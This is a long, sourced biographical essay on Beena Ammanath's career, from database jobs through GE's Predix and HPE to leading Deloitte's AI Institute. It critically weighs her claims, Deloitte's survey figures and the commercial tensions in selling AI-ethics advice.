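# Beena Ammanath's career: from corporate data work to Deloitte's Global AI Institute

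## Computer science studies and early data jobs, from the 1990s to 2013

Beena Ammanath is a computer scientist who leads the Global Deloitte AI Institute, the consulting firm Deloitte's centre for research and publicity on business uses of artificial intelligence. Deloitte's *Beena Ammanath*, the firm's profile of her, lists her as executive director, as does CES's *Beena Ammanath*, her speaker page for the technology fair in January 2026. She came to Deloitte from data science at General Electric (GE) and AI work at Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Before that, she had worked with databases for about twenty years, for employers including a telephone company, an online stockbroker and a bank.

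Nearly everything on record about those twenty years comes from Ammanath's interviews or from biographies published by her employers and event organisers. The biographies repeat one list of companies (GE, HPE, Thomson Reuters, British Telecom, Bank of America, E*TRADE and some startups) without dates or job titles. Deloitte alone has the list in two profiles titled *Beena Ammanath*, the current one and what looks like an older one, so the repetition adds little evidence. The main source for dates and posts is Stackforce's *Beena Ammanath*, which appears to copy her LinkedIn profile. It gives years but no reliable months, and much of it is unconfirmed elsewhere.

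### Studies in India

Ammanath studied computer science in India in the early 1990s, as she recalled in *Beena Ammanath*, an episode of the technology podcast Modern CTO. The course covered AI as theory, and students lacked the computing power and data to build much with it. In an interview for the technology careers podcast Develomentor, the fullest account of her early working life, she said she used the programming language Pascal and the database program FoxPro as a student. Mathematics came easily to her, though she would still not say she enjoys it, and her favourite subject was history.

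Ammanath has a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science and an MBA, as she told HPE, then her employer, in the 2019 piece *Learn more about the Business Leader- Technology Playmaker of the Year*. The MBA was in finance, according to the biography that the podcast FutureOfData published while she was at GE. Where and when she took it is unknown. Stackforce says she took her first degree at Fergusson College in Pune and her second at the University of Pune. Both are plausible but unconfirmed, since neither Deloitte nor HPE names a university. Stackforce is also the only source for her work as an adjunct at the University of Pune from 1993 to 1998, teaching subjects that included compiler construction and advanced database systems.

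After her master's degree, she considered a doctorate and seems to have begun some research. By her account on Develomentor, she learned from this that her strength lay between core technology and its application, a conclusion she returned to later when she had to choose between two career ladders.

The year she started work is uncertain. TDWI (2015), an association for data professionals, credited her that March with more than 22 years' experience in data, which puts her start in early 1993 at the latest. But she told the women's careers site Fairygodboss that her career began after her master's degree, and she could hardly have finished two degrees begun in the early 1990s by then. Either she entered university somewhat earlier than she remembers, or the 22 years include something before her first full job. The earliest job Stackforce lists for her, the teaching post, also dates from 1993.

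### From SQL scripts to data warehouses

Ammanath's first job out of college was as an SQL developer. SQL is the standard language for querying relational databases, which keep records in linked tables. A few lines of it can find every customer in one city who has an unpaid bill. She worked with Microsoft's database SQL Server and a program called JAM, which she told Modern CTO no longer exists. She did not name the employer. Stackforce lists an internship at Honeywell from 1994, then two years as a software engineer at Data Solutions and Systems, and either could be the employer.

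From there she became a database administrator (DBA), the person who keeps a company's databases running, secure and fast. On Develomentor she put these jobs in a different order, with the DBA work first and the SQL work third. Her account on Modern CTO is more specific about the first job and is probably more accurate, and in any case the work overlapped. She described her early software engineering as mostly writing long SQL scripts, "still very closely tied to the database side of things". She was drawn further towards data because she could analyse something and learn from it quickly, whereas programming in those days demanded so much attention to syntax that results came slowly. Data work also felt more mathematical to her.

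British Telecom is the first well-known company on her CV. According to Stackforce, she worked there from 1997 to 1999 as lead system architect on two products. One was Service View, a website where BT's major customers could order telecom products and check the status of past orders. The other was a telesales system that showed operators information about a caller as soon as the call came in. Stackforce is the only source for both descriptions. Both products belong to a familiar type, the online transaction processing (OLTP) system, which records each order or payment as it happens and finds single records quickly.

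Ammanath told Fairygodboss that she had worked at "Silicon Valley dotcom startups", but did not name them. Stackforce lists only one from the dot-com boom, HelloAsia, a rewards website focused on Asia, where she was head of data from 1999 to 2001.

She was director of business intelligence at E*TRADE, an online stockbroker for private investors, from 2001 to 2005, again according to Stackforce. Business intelligence is reporting and analysis of a company's past data, and it needs a different kind of database from the ones she had worked on at BT. A transaction system can easily fetch one customer's last order, but to compare trading by customers who joined last spring with trading by those who joined the year before, it has to read millions of records while other customers are trying to place orders. IBM (2006), which was selling banks a solution at the time, wrote that transaction systems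 were not designed for analysis, that their data was diverse and complex, and that analysts' access to them slowed the business down.

The remedy was the data warehouse, a separate database that gathers records from many systems so that they can be analysed together. Software copies records out of each source system, converts them to common formats and loads them into the warehouse, a process called ETL (extract, transform, load). Analysts then query the copy instead of the live systems. Ammanath reminisced on Modern CTO about "Snowflake schemas", in which a central table holds a row for each event, such as a share trade, and links to smaller tables that describe the customer, the share and the date. Those tables branch into smaller ones still, so that a fact such as a branch office's region is stored only once. IBM's examples of how a bank could use a data warehouse were risk management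 and compliance reporting, managing customer relationships, and working out profitability.

In the HPE interview, she said this work was limited to using data to see "what happened", and that companies only later used predictive analytics and AI to estimate "what will happen". Available descriptions of her jobs before GE suggest that they mostly involved analyzing past events.

### What "Bank of America" and "Thomson Reuters" stand for

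Stackforce lists Ammanath as data and analytics lead from 2005 to 2012 in a single entry for Bank of America, First Republic Bank and Merrill Lynch. The description in that entry is of First Republic, a San Francisco private bank for wealthy clients that changed owners repeatedly in those years.

Merrill Lynch acquired First Republic on 21 September 2007, according to General Atlantic (2010), an investment firm that later bought into the bank. Bank of America acquired First Republic when it took over Merrill in January 2009, and by October it had agreed to sell the bank. A Bank of America spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *BofA to sell First Republic Bank to private investors* (2009) that First Republic "wasn't a core business". Parmee (2010) reported the sale's completion on 2 July 2010 in *Colony Completes MBO At First Republic*.

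Bank of America owned First Republic for about eighteen months of the seven years in Stackforce's entry, and it left the smaller bank alone. Merrill had promised that First Republic would keep its name, management and headquarters. First Republic's chief operating officer, Katherine August-deWilde, said in American Banker's *First Republic Regains Its Status as an Independent Bank* that nothing had changed under either owner. If Stackforce is right, "Bank of America" on Ammanath's CV mostly refers to data work at a regional private bank with $19 billion in assets, rather than a job at what was then the largest American lender. TDWI's 2015 biography names British Telecom, E*TRADE and Thomson Reuters as past employers but not Bank of America, though it gives them only as examples.

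Stackforce lists Ammanath as data insights lead at Thomson Reuters for about a year, from 2012 to 2013. It describes the business as MarkMonitor, a San Francisco company that Thomson Reuters (2012) finished buying on 4 September 2012. MarkMonitor protects brands online by looking for counterfeit goods, pirated films and music, fraudulent search advertisements and web addresses that imitate a company's name. Its customers included more than half of the Fortune 100 brands. Stackforce gives only years, so Ammanath may have joined before or after the purchase.

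From 2005 to 2013, Ammanath probably worked at two mid-sized San Francisco firms, where a data lead works much more directly with the databases than at the head office of a global corporation. The list of her employers names the parent company, which is a common and acceptable practice, and the parent was her employer for part of the period. But readers who take the list at face value will think she moved between the head offices of global corporations.

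### Two turns in the career

On Develomentor, Ammanath described two decisions that shaped how she worked. She gave no dates or employers for either.

The first decision was whether to manage people. Ammanath had gradually begun doing so as junior colleagues arrived, first as a mentor and then as their formal manager, until she and her employer had to decide which career track she would follow. Large technology companies usually offer two. Engineers on the technical track can reach a rank such as chief architect or technical fellow, with a standing comparable to a manager's, while those on the management track run teams. Ammanath chose management. She said she likes technology but is not fascinated by it for its own sake, and wanted to see what it could do for a business. She also enjoys working with people.

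She partly reversed that choice after she had her first child. She had been leading a fairly large team at a senior level, but moved to a job as an architect, designing systems without managing staff, so that she would have more time. She stayed in that job for five years.

The timing was lucky, because Hadoop was just arriving. Hadoop is free software, first released in 2006, for what the industry came to call big data, meaning data sets too large or varied for one conventional database. It cuts a file into blocks and spreads them over many ordinary computers. Each computer runs the same small program on its own blocks, and a further step combines the results. To count how often each customer logged in over ten years, a hundred machines would each count their own share of the records and then pool the totals. An SQL developer used to sending one query to one database has to learn to break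 problems up this way, and Ammanath called it "a very different style of programming" from what she had studied. She doubts she would have learned it had she stayed in management.

The five years are hard to place. The only architect's title on Stackforce is the one at BT, which ended well before Hadoop existed. Hadoop's release date suggests that the five years fell during her time at First Republic, where she was "data and analytics lead" for seven years. That title is vague enough to cover both an architect's job and a return to management, but this placement is an inference she has not confirmed.

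She returned to management believing that nobody can run an engineering team without up-to-date technical knowledge. She thought a manager should be able to talk to executives and, the same day, to engineers about their code. She said on Develomentor that she could no longer program as she had ten or fifteen years earlier, but that she could still look over a data scientist's shoulder and spot small things in the code, and that this earned her respect.

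In a 2018 page on Ammanath, Alameda County attributed her support for programmes that help women return to work to her own experience. By her own account, though, her step back was a change of jobs rather than a break from work, so her case differs slightly from that of the women she wanted to help. In a 2017 TechNewsWorld interview, *GE Digital VP Beena Ammanath*, she proposed internships for women returning after a break and asked employers not to judge a career as a "linear track".

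### The "career mosaic"

Ammanath calls a career like hers a "career mosaic," a set of jobs in different industries or functions that together give a person more to offer than a lifetime in one of them. She contrasts it with joining a company after college and staying for fifty years. She acknowledges that people who do that get very good at one thing, but says they never have to try it in another setting.

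Ammanath says that once she knew everybody and could do a job well, she took her comfort as a signal to go and learn something else. New technology would come along anyway in her field, so she looked for new industries and took her data skills with her. She made a similar case to Joshua New in *5 Q’s for Beena Ammanath*, an interview about how data science skills apply across domains. She has also said more than once that she did not plan these moves.

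The advice is reasonable, and her next move fits it, since she joined GE in 2013, according to Stackforce, with no background in manufacturing. Her earlier career fits it less well. If Stackforce's dates are right, she spent eleven of the sixteen years from 1997 to 2013 in finance, at E*TRADE and then First Republic. The "retail" listed among her industries in later biographies may partly refer to banking, since she used the phrase "retail banking" to Fairygodboss and none of the large companies on her list is a retailer. What changed most often in this period was the kind of data work she did, from transaction systems to warehouses and then to Hadoop.

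## Industrial data science at GE and AI at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, 2013 to 2019

GE built jet engines, gas turbines, locomotives and medical scanners, and when Ammanath joined in 2013 it was trying to become a software company too. Many of its machines carried sensors that recorded data such as vibration. GE planned to gather the readings, look for patterns that come before a breakdown, and sell other companies the software to do the same. It called the connected machines the Industrial Internet, and Predix was the platform that would collect and analyse their data. Robotics and Automation News (2018) likened the idea to an operating system for industrial equipment that was meant to make GE a top-ten software company.

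### Turning GE's models into products

GE launched its Predix platform at a company conference in Chicago the year Ammanath arrived. Few customers came, she recalled in GE's *How Predix is driving the Industrial Internet of Things* (2016), and the platform was then "more in PowerPoint than reality". By November 2016 the conference drew more than 3,000 people, most from outside GE, and the company had spent over $1 billion on Predix.

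Ammanath described her role to New in a September 2016 interview for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. GE's data teams had built analytical models and data sets for internal use, and her job was to turn them into products on Predix that any industrial company could use. By the end of that year the catalogue held about 100 models, which customers could try free for 60 days. She compared the models to Lego blocks. A factory owner might combine one that cleans up sensor readings with another that flags unusual readings to build an app without hiring data scientists. The customer she had in mind was a small manufacturer she had met that makes only transmissions for school buses.

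How much such a firm could borrow from GE depends on the model. Software that flags unusual readings can work on almost any machine once it has learned that machine's normal readings, but a model of how a gas turbine wears out is little help with a bus transmission. GE described the catalogue's models as built for its own equipment, though the recent additions included general tools such as anomaly detection.

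The evidence that the products worked came from GE. One partner reported building an app three times faster than usual. In *How GE is Building the Digital Industrial World with Data Science*, a May 2016 Informa Connect interview promoting a conference talk, Ammanath said GE's own factories had cut unplanned downtime by 10–20%, but she didn't say how many factories. That December she told GE's website that the company had used plant data to predict machine breakdowns at two "fully digital" factories, so the saving may come from very few sites.

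Predix fell short of GE's hopes. In July 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that GE Digital, the software division, had technical problems and weakening sales, and that GE planned a sale but had not said exactly what it was selling. According to Robotics and Automation News, former chief executive Jeff Immelt put GE's spending on analytics software and machine learning at about $4 billion. That December, GE (2018) announced that it would move Predix and its other industrial software into a separate GE-owned company with $1.2 billion in annual software revenue. It was also selling most of ServiceMax, a field-service software firm that Ammanath had expected to speed up GE's work on tools for repair engineers. GE had paid almost $1 billion for ServiceMax in 2016, according to TechTarget's *Predix platform may benefit from GE Digital spinoff*.

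GE has since split into three companies. One of them, GE Vernova, agreed to sell its Proficy software business to the investment firm TPG for $600 million, as its lawyers DLA Piper (2026) announced in March. Proficy makes the kind of control-room and factory software that GE's 2018 plan grouped with Predix.

Ammanath left before GE put the business up for sale. The number of customers who bought models from her catalogue is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether her products did better or worse than the rest of Predix.

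### The jet engine example

Ammanath's best example of industrial data science, which she gave to New, was about GE's aircraft engines. Some of them had begun to need unscheduled maintenance more often. Readings from the engines showed a problem but not its cause. GE then added its internal operating records and outside weather data, and grouped the engines by the conditions they flew in. The grouping pointed to hot, harsh environments in places like the Middle East and China, where engines clogged, ran hotter and lost efficiency. GE learned that washing the engines more often kept them in better condition and made them last longer.

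The grouping matters more than the amount of data. An average over the whole fleet hides the difference between engines from mild and harsh climates. An airline that flies only in the Gulf has nothing to compare its engines with, since they all wear in much the same way. GE could make the comparison because it had data on every engine it had made, and Ammanath credited the result to that. This is a good argument for why a manufacturer might sell this kind of analysis to its customers. She didn't say how many engines were involved or how much longer they lasted, and because she said "we", it is unclear whether her own team did the work.

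New also asked her how the Industrial Internet differed from the consumer one. Ammanath thought the methods were similar but the stakes were different. If an online shop can predict that its shopping cart will crash, it can prevent this and keep some customers loyal. When an algorithm predicts that a jet engine part is about to fail, the airline can replace it before a plane is grounded and passengers are delayed. She called this industrial use "mission critical". An online shop also finds out about its mistakes quickly because it serves thousands of customers a day, while engine failures are rare, so there are few of them to train a maintenance model on.

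Years later, Ammanath said on Modern CTO that her team was looking for the causes of engine failure when it found that the data also showed how each pilot flew, including who pushed the thrust hard enough to wear the engine down. Someone asked whether this belonged in pilots' performance reviews. The team asked the US Federal Aviation Administration and learned that it had no guidelines. They decided to keep the information out of reviews and carry on predicting failures. She thought it would be better used in training, with game-like rewards for flying gently. She didn't say whether any airline tried this. The story is an early example of the ethical questions she later took up at Deloitte.

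### Job titles at GE and HPE

Ammanath was an executive director at GE from at least May to September 2016 and a vice president by December, so GE probably promoted her that autumn. Sources differ on the rest of her title. GE's website called her executive director for data and analytics, while New called her executive director for data science. After she became vice president, GE described her area as "data analytics", TechNewsWorld called it "data and analytics" in February 2017, and the IT History Society called it "innovation". The IT History Society also credits her with shaping Predix.

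The title of AnalyticsWeek's podcast page, *Beena Ammanath, Head of Data Science, GE*, leaves out a word from her job title, which the biography on the same page gives as Head of Data Science Products. The longer title fits the job she described to New. Omitting "Products" makes it seem that she ran data science for all of GE, but GE Digital had its own chief data science officer in 2015, Matt Denesuk, whom Montague (2015) interviewed in *The essential tools of industrial data science*.

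She moved to HPE, which sells servers, storage and related services to businesses, sometime between February 2017 and June 2018. Sources give her job title there as vice president, usually "global" vice president, for some combination of AI, data, innovation and digital transformation. Experian's *Why the AI Industry Must Embrace Diversity* includes "New Tech Incubation" in her job title. On Modern CTO she said she had been HPE's "CTO for AI", a title that HPE's own pages on her do not use.

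Ammanath's work at HPE is poorly documented. The company's 2019 profile of her covers her career, her nonprofit and an award, but almost none of her work there. The most specific evidence is a 2018 HPE article under her name, *Making Blockchain Enterprise Ready*, which isn't about AI. A blockchain is a record of transactions that several organisations keep jointly, so that none of them can change it unnoticed. In the article, Ammanath announced that HPE had become a founding member of a blockchain group started by the German software company SAP, and described three services for customers: a workshop to choose a use for the technology, a trial of one use, and a full installation. The two companies hoped to help customers check that computer chips were genuine and track goods through global trade.

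The article shows that her job extended to new technology in general, as some of her titles suggest, and that she helped HPE promote its consulting services, but it does not show that she designed or ran those services. No account of an AI product or project from her time at HPE is as detailed as her accounts of Predix.

### From one conference talk to ChickTech

Ammanath did not speak in public for most of her career. She told Develomentor that she was a "heads down get the work done kind of person" until a friend who was organising a big data conference asked her to give a keynote, probably around 2014. She planned to hurry back to work afterwards, but a line of women was waiting to thank her when she came off the stage. They pointed out that she was the only woman speaking that day. She said she had not thought of herself as a role model because she was no Sheryl Sandberg or Indra Nooyi,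 both well-known executives at the time.

Ammanath joined the board of ChickTech, a nonprofit that recruits girls and women into technology and tries to keep them there. She also spoke and blogged, partly to help with recruiting. Some of her employers did not attract the best software and data people, and she had noticed that candidates look up the manager they would be working for.

In her 2016 and 2017 interviews, she argued that too much effort went into recruiting girls and too little into keeping women who already had technical jobs. She blamed unconscious bias and a lack of support for families, and said she had experienced both. She told New that, according to a Harvard Business Review report, women are 41% of qualified scientists, engineers and technologists on the lower rungs of companies, but "more than 54%" of them drop out between their mid and late thirties.

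The report is *The Athena Factor*, a 2008 study led by Sylvia Ann Hewlett of the Center for Work-Life Policy. Ammanath has the first number right. The second should be 52%, according to *Sex and the City*, a summary by NCWIT, an organisation for women in computing, and *Where Have All the Women Gone?* (2008), by NSPE, a society of engineers. The two-point difference hardly matters, but the timing does. In the study, 52% is the share of women who eventually leave, and departures peak in the mid to late thirties. Ammanath has them all leaving within about five years. The figures were also eight years old when she used them.

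In *No Girls Allowed?*, an interview on GE's website, Ammanath (2016) also said that 56% of women in technology leave their employers in mid-career, twice the rate for men. She named no source. Leaving an employer is much less serious than leaving the field, and Ammanath herself left GE for HPE.

### Humans For AI

Ammanath's nonprofit, Humans For AI, came out of the same concern. She told Modern CTO that she set it up in 2016, but *Executive Interview* (2020), a profile first published by AI Trends, and *Humans for Ai*, GoFundMe's charity listing, both give 2017. The most likely explanation is that she began organising it in 2016 and registered it the following year.

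In *The Last Word*, a magazine essay, Ammanath recalled struggling to find women or people of colour when she built data science teams. She had also watched the internet and the mobile phone create new occupations, such as app developer, which the same kinds of people then filled. Companies could have trained more women for those jobs, and she wanted them to train more women for the new jobs in AI before those were filled in the same way.

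Ammanath did not expect everyone to become a data scientist. An AI product also needs designers, testers, project managers and product managers, who decide what to build. These jobs require knowledge of the field in which people will use the product, and she thought the next good ideas would come from there. She said on Develomentor that computer scientists like her interviewed a health professional and then built something on their own, but that in future a doctor or nurse would have to take part throughout. Humans For AI therefore set out to teach nurses, teachers, lawyers and other professionals enough about AI to take these jobs, concentrating on women and minorities. Most nurses and schoolteachers are already women, which makes the plan more practical.

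It explains AI in the terms of each profession. Ammanath complained that anyone who looks up "machine learning" finds an explanation written for people with computer science degrees. An accountant should start with fraud detection, which she already understands, and then learn how software might pick out unusual payments. She learns only at the end that this is called "unsupervised learning", meaning that the software finds patterns without examples labelled in advance. The first goal is for people to be able to follow a newspaper article about AI. Those who want to go further get a list of courses for the job that interests them.

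The organisation relies on volunteers. While Ammanath was at HPE, it had more than 70 volunteers and five officers, including a chief technology officer and a chief financial officer, according to Sukhadeve's *Humans For AI*. It planned to release free AI products and write courses for high schools and particular industries.

Humans For AI's stated mission, on its community page, is "1 million diverse humans in AI by 2025". That date has passed, and there is no sign of a count. The largest class with a reported size had 40 people, at the University of California, Berkeley, before the pandemic. Seven of them came from a centre for survivors of human trafficking, and Ammanath has said that teaching them still gives her goosebumps. The nonprofit has also held a session with the Girl Scouts and sent college students to teach high-schoolers in poorer areas. These projects are worthwhile but small.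 Nothing available shows how active the organisation is now or how many students went on to work in AI, which was the aim of the plan.

### Diverse teams and biased systems

Humans For AI says on its Meetup page that fair AI systems "require a diverse workforce of humans". In *The Last Word*, Ammanath makes the milder claim that people with different perspectives can catch biases before they become entrenched in a model. She cites no study comparing systems built by diverse teams with those built by others, so the claim depends on her experience and its own plausibility.

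Her example is software that screens job applications. If a company has mostly hired men, a model trained on its past decisions may learn to rate men higher. A woman on the team might be quicker to ask how female applicants fare. But the bias comes from the hiring records, and any team can find it by comparing results for men and women. A diverse team that skips the comparison could easily miss it, because this kind of bias shows up over thousands of applications and seldom in a single one. Diversity probably helps most with deciding what to test, but it can't replace the testing.

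Ammanath's plan would "surround this homogeneous group of data scientists with diversity" by bringing newcomers into the jobs around them. Their authority to act on the results also matters, since a junior tester usually can't hold back a biased system, while a product manager may be able to.

Her work at GE better supports a related claim, that AI teams need people who know the subject. She points out that nobody can predict engine failures well without understanding how engines work. That is a reason to hire engineers and nurses of any background. Humans For AI treats expertise and diversity as one goal because it recruits women and minorities who are experts in their fields. But a hospital could put five experienced nurses on an AI project who all see patients in much the same way.

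## Leading Deloitte's AI Institute and its trustworthy AI work since 2020

Ammanath joined Deloitte Consulting LLP, part of Deloitte's US firm, as a managing director, probably in the autumn of 2019. The date is an estimate based on two podcasts. She was introduced on Develomentor with that title and no mention of an AI institute, so the recording most likely predates the institute's opening in June 2020. On Modern CTO she said she had been at Deloitte "for about eighteen months". The host had just read a New York Times article about AI and accounting jobs, probably one from March 2021, which would put her start around September 2019.

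Deloitte (2020) announced the Deloitte AI Institute on 24 June 2020, with Ammanath as executive director. The institute would be a centre for "research, eminence and applied innovation", where "eminence" is a consultants' term for a reputation as an expert. It would build a network of academics, start-ups, investors and research groups, and Deloitte would draw on this network to help companies choose uses for AI, turn trials into working systems and secure them. Nitin Mittal, one of the firm's two AI leaders, said the aim was to "help our clients lead". The institute would also work on ethics with outside specialists to "raise awareness and provide services".

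Ammanath explained on Modern CTO why a company might want such a network. A company that needs to predict jet engine failures, for example, should first look for a finished product that it can train on its own data. If there is none, a start-up may be working on one, and the company could invest in it or buy it. Failing that, a doctoral student may be close to a solution. Only then should the company build its own system, using its own data scientists or an outside vendor. It will also have to learn the regulations in each country. Few companies can keep up with all these groups, and she wanted the institute to do it for them. The order is sensible because it leaves the most laborious option until last. Deloitte can also sell advice at every step and act as the outside vendor if the company decides to build.

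A week after the launch, *Deloitte Opens AI Institute* (Vizard, 2020) quoted her as saying that companies were still experimenting and had no "fixed playbook yet". In about February 2026, she said on the AI-First Podcast, whose host works for the software company Box, that there was still "no single playbook" for using AI in, say, a pharmaceutical company, and that the institute was trying to build up best practices. The technology had changed a great deal in between, which partly explains why there was still no playbook, but this is a modest result for almost six years of collecting best practices.

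### From a US centre to a global network

The institute spread quickly at first. By 30 October 2020 it had branches, which Deloitte called nodes, in the UK, Germany, Canada and China, according to Consultancy.asia's *Deloitte brings its Artificial Intelligence Institute to China* (2020). In four months, Ammanath had gone from heading a US centre to leading the whole network, with Deloitte's global analytics leader, Costi Perricos, as sponsor.

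Sources at the firm expected five more centres within months. Nine months later, Consultancy.com.au's *Deloitte launches latest AI research institute in Australia* (2021) listed only one new centre, the Australian one, which Kellie Nuttall would lead from Melbourne. The centres have their own leaders, and it is unclear how much authority Ammanath has over them. Joseph Chu ran the Chinese centre while remaining Deloitte China's chief digital officer, so a centre may be more like a group of colleagues with a shared name than a separate research organisation.

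### The State of AI survey

Much of the institute's work is for executives. Its main publication is *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of business leaders. Ammanath said on the AI-First Podcast that the survey came out every quarter when generative AI was new and had since gone back to once a year, though 2026 has had two editions, in January and October. Deloitte also lists the *AI Dossier*, a catalogue of more than 135 uses of AI in seven industries, among the institute's publications.

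Deloitte published the October edition of *The State of AI in the Enterprise* with a press release, *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026). Of the 3,500 senior leaders surveyed, 81% said AI had made decisions and execution faster, but only 25% said they were deeply transforming their business. The share reporting revenue gains from AI was 28%, up from 20% in January. While 60% had redesigned jobs around AI to at least a moderate degree, only 15% called the changes extensive or complete. Most (71%) tracked their total bill for running AI models, but only 44% tracked the cost per unit of use. A quarter made at least moderate use of "physical AI", such as robots, and 48% expected to within two years, though only 19% rated their expertise in it as high.

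Deloitte's summary gives no survey dates or countries for the October edition. For the January edition, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries and six industries in August and September 2025. All were at director level or above and directly involved in their company's AI projects. Half worked in IT and half in other parts of the business. Deloitte aimed to study organisations "on the leading edge of AI", according to the method note in *The State of AI in the Enterprise*.

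Such a sample overstates how far along ordinary companies are, and the respondents are also judging their own projects. Changes between editions are probably more informative than the levels in any one edition, if the samples are alike. By that measure, revenue gains have become more common but transformation has stalled. The share of leaders who said AI was having a transformative effect on their company was also 25% in January, though the questions may have differed.

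When Ammanath spoke to Modern CTO, her favourite number was from a much earlier edition, in which 95% of the companies furthest ahead with AI had concerns about its ethical risks. She found this hopeful, because companies that were already worried could move on from debate to solutions. In the January 2026 edition, only 21% of the companies planning to use AI agents had a mature way of governing them. The two figures measure different things, but companies seem to have worried about AI for years without building the controls.

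### Three streams and the limits of bias

Ammanath also led Deloitte's Trustworthy AI practice. On Modern CTO, she explained its purpose by describing three "parallel streams". In the first, researchers are still developing the core technology, such as deep learning. In the second, companies are already applying it, which she compared to driving a car while engineers are still designing its engine. The third is the consequences of those applications beyond the value companies hope to create, including ethics, regulation and risk. She said companies neither tracked nor measured these consequences, and that Deloitte used "trustworthy AI" to mean dealing with them.

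Under Deloitte's Trustworthy AI framework, an AI system should be fair and impartial, transparent and explainable, responsible and accountable, robust and reliable, respectful of privacy, and safe and secure. Ammanath thinks the importance of these six dimensions depends on what the system is for. When a model predicts the failure of a factory machine, she said, "Bias and fairness don't matter", but robustness, reliability and security do. The predictions are about equipment rather than people, but a missed failure can stop a production line, and an intruder can hide a failure by altering the sensor readings.

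She is right about the prediction itself, but companies can use the same data for other purposes. If an airline had used GE's engine data to review its pilots, as someone suggested to her team, fairness would have mattered a great deal. A pilot based in the Gulf, where the heat is hard on engines, would have scored worse than an equally careful pilot in Norway. This supports her broader point that the ethics depend on the use, but it also means a company can't decide once, when it builds a model, that fairness is irrelevant.

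She takes the same approach to regulation. "I think we cannot ban any technology as is," she told Modern CTO. She wanted rules for particular uses or industries, because she thinks companies will innovate faster with guardrails. She gave facial recognition as an example of a technology that might have some ethical uses. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face relies on software similar to that of a police camera that picks strangers out of a crowd, so a ban on the software would stop both.

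Rules about how AI is used are harder to enforce than rules about the technology itself, because an inspector can more easily find out whether a police force owns face-recognition software than what its officers do with it. General-purpose AI models add to the difficulty, since one model may draft letters at a bank and summarise patients' notes at a hospital without its maker knowing about either. Ammanath said in 2026 that nobody can have tested a new model in every scenario. Her approach therefore leaves much of the checking to the bank and the hospital, which are the kinds of organisations that hire Deloitte.

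### Two books

The book *Trustworthy AI* (2022) applies this argument to one industry after another, drawing on Ammanath's own jobs. On the AI-First Podcast, she said it covers what trust in AI means in different businesses and how a company can achieve it. A maps app can recommend a route without an explanation, but she says medicine can't use "black box algorithms", whose workings nobody can inspect. That seems too strict. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown they are effective, and a hospital could test a diagnostic model in much the same way. Ammanath said the book did "okay" at first and became a bestseller about 18 months later, after ChatGPT had made its subject popular, but she gave no sales figures.

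Ammanath wrote *Zero Latency Leadership* (2023) for leaders in any kind of business. She argues that they all now need to understand the basics of AI, know which tools exist, and be able to manage the people and risks that come with them. The book describes the qualities she thinks such leaders need and introduces the technologies she expects to matter most over the next ten years, including quantum computing and space technology. She had long wanted engineering managers to keep up with technology, and in this book she extends the idea to all business leaders. Develomentor also credits her as co-author of an earlier book, *AI Transforming Business*.

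### The trouble with selling ethics advice

A firm that sells both AI projects and advice on making them ethical has a financial reason to conclude that most projects should go ahead with some advice. The October 2026 report ends with six recommendations, such as tracking costs more closely and matching oversight to how freely an AI system can act, but none is to use less AI. The institute's figure on how few companies govern their agents well also appears in a brochure in which Deloitte and Google Cloud promote AI platforms. Even the case for ethics can sound commercial. At the institute's launch, Irfan Saif, the firm's other AI leader, said safeguards would "help protect reputation and future performance".

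The best reply is that companies need practical methods, and Ammanath has said much the same. She thought AI ethics had spent too long in a "philosophical debate phase". A bank that wants to treat loan applicants fairly must still decide which groups to compare, how large a gap between them is acceptable and who can stop a launch. A consultancy that has watched many banks attempt this may well give better answers than a philosopher, and it would also suffer if a client's system failed in public.

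I would trust such a firm more on how to run a project than on whether to run it. Ammanath's good example of turning down a use of data, the pilots' reviews, dates from her time at GE, when no client was paying her for advice. A public case of Deloitte telling a client to abandon a profitable AI system would answer the objection better than a framework can.

In 2025 Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained AI-generated errors, including references to research that does not exist. There is no sign that Ammanath or the institute was involved, and Deloitte's national firms are legally separate. But the report failed on reliability, one of the framework's dimensions, and a person checking the references would have caught the problem. Getting Deloitte's staff of about 470,000 to follow a framework is much harder than publishing one.

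### Her forecast about programming

On Develomentor, Ammanath bet that programming "the way we do it today" would be gone within 15 years. She expected people to stop writing structured code and use something "more human friendly" instead. She said this in 2019 or 2020, so the deadline is about 2035.

Less than halfway to that date, she looks right about the direction and perhaps too cautious about the speed. A programmer in late 2026 can describe a feature in plain English to a coding agent, which writes the code, runs it and corrects its own mistakes. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that about two in ten organisations, and 31% of the larger ones, were using coding agents at scale. Nearly a third had decided not to buy some software because they could build it themselves with such tools.

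Agents still mostly write in the same programming languages as people did, though, and people still review much of the result. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that in August, 56% of organisations using autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered, but it gives no sign that human review is about to disappear.

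Ammanath also tends to underestimate how long old code lasts. She told Modern CTO that COBOL, assembly language and Pascal, which she had studied, no longer exist, but many banks still run on COBOL. By 2035, probably few people will write code by hand, but someone will still have to maintain older code.

### AI agents and her present job

In January 2026 CES listed Ammanath for a session on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. CES advertised examples of agents "streamlining operations and cutting costs". She sounded more cautious on the AI-First Podcast a month later, saying that AI should be "human-led and AI powered" because it still makes things up and is not reliable in every use.

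In 2020 Ammanath told Vizard that AI was unlikely to run a whole process without human guidance any time soon. In the October 2026 survey, however, 40% of leaders let AI act without human approval to at least a moderate degree, and for 23% it was unclear who would answer for a bad outcome. The Google Cloud brochure predicts that "human-in-the-loop" work will become "human-on-the-loop", with people supervising AI and stepping in when needed. But many executives share her caution. In an August 2026 Deloitte survey of US leaders, 70% did not feel they could trust and govern agents.

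Her best argument for caution is the scale of the harm an AI mistake can do. She dislikes comparisons of AI to a growing child. Her own two children are at college, and their mistakes affect them and a few people around them, while one mistake by an AI system can affect millions, and someone then has to correct millions of cases. She therefore wants AI to be more reliable than people. When the podcast's host asked whether anyone expects a doctor to be right all the time, she said no, but that people do expect technology to be 100% accurate. In her view, a clinician should not fully trust an agent that is less accurate than that.

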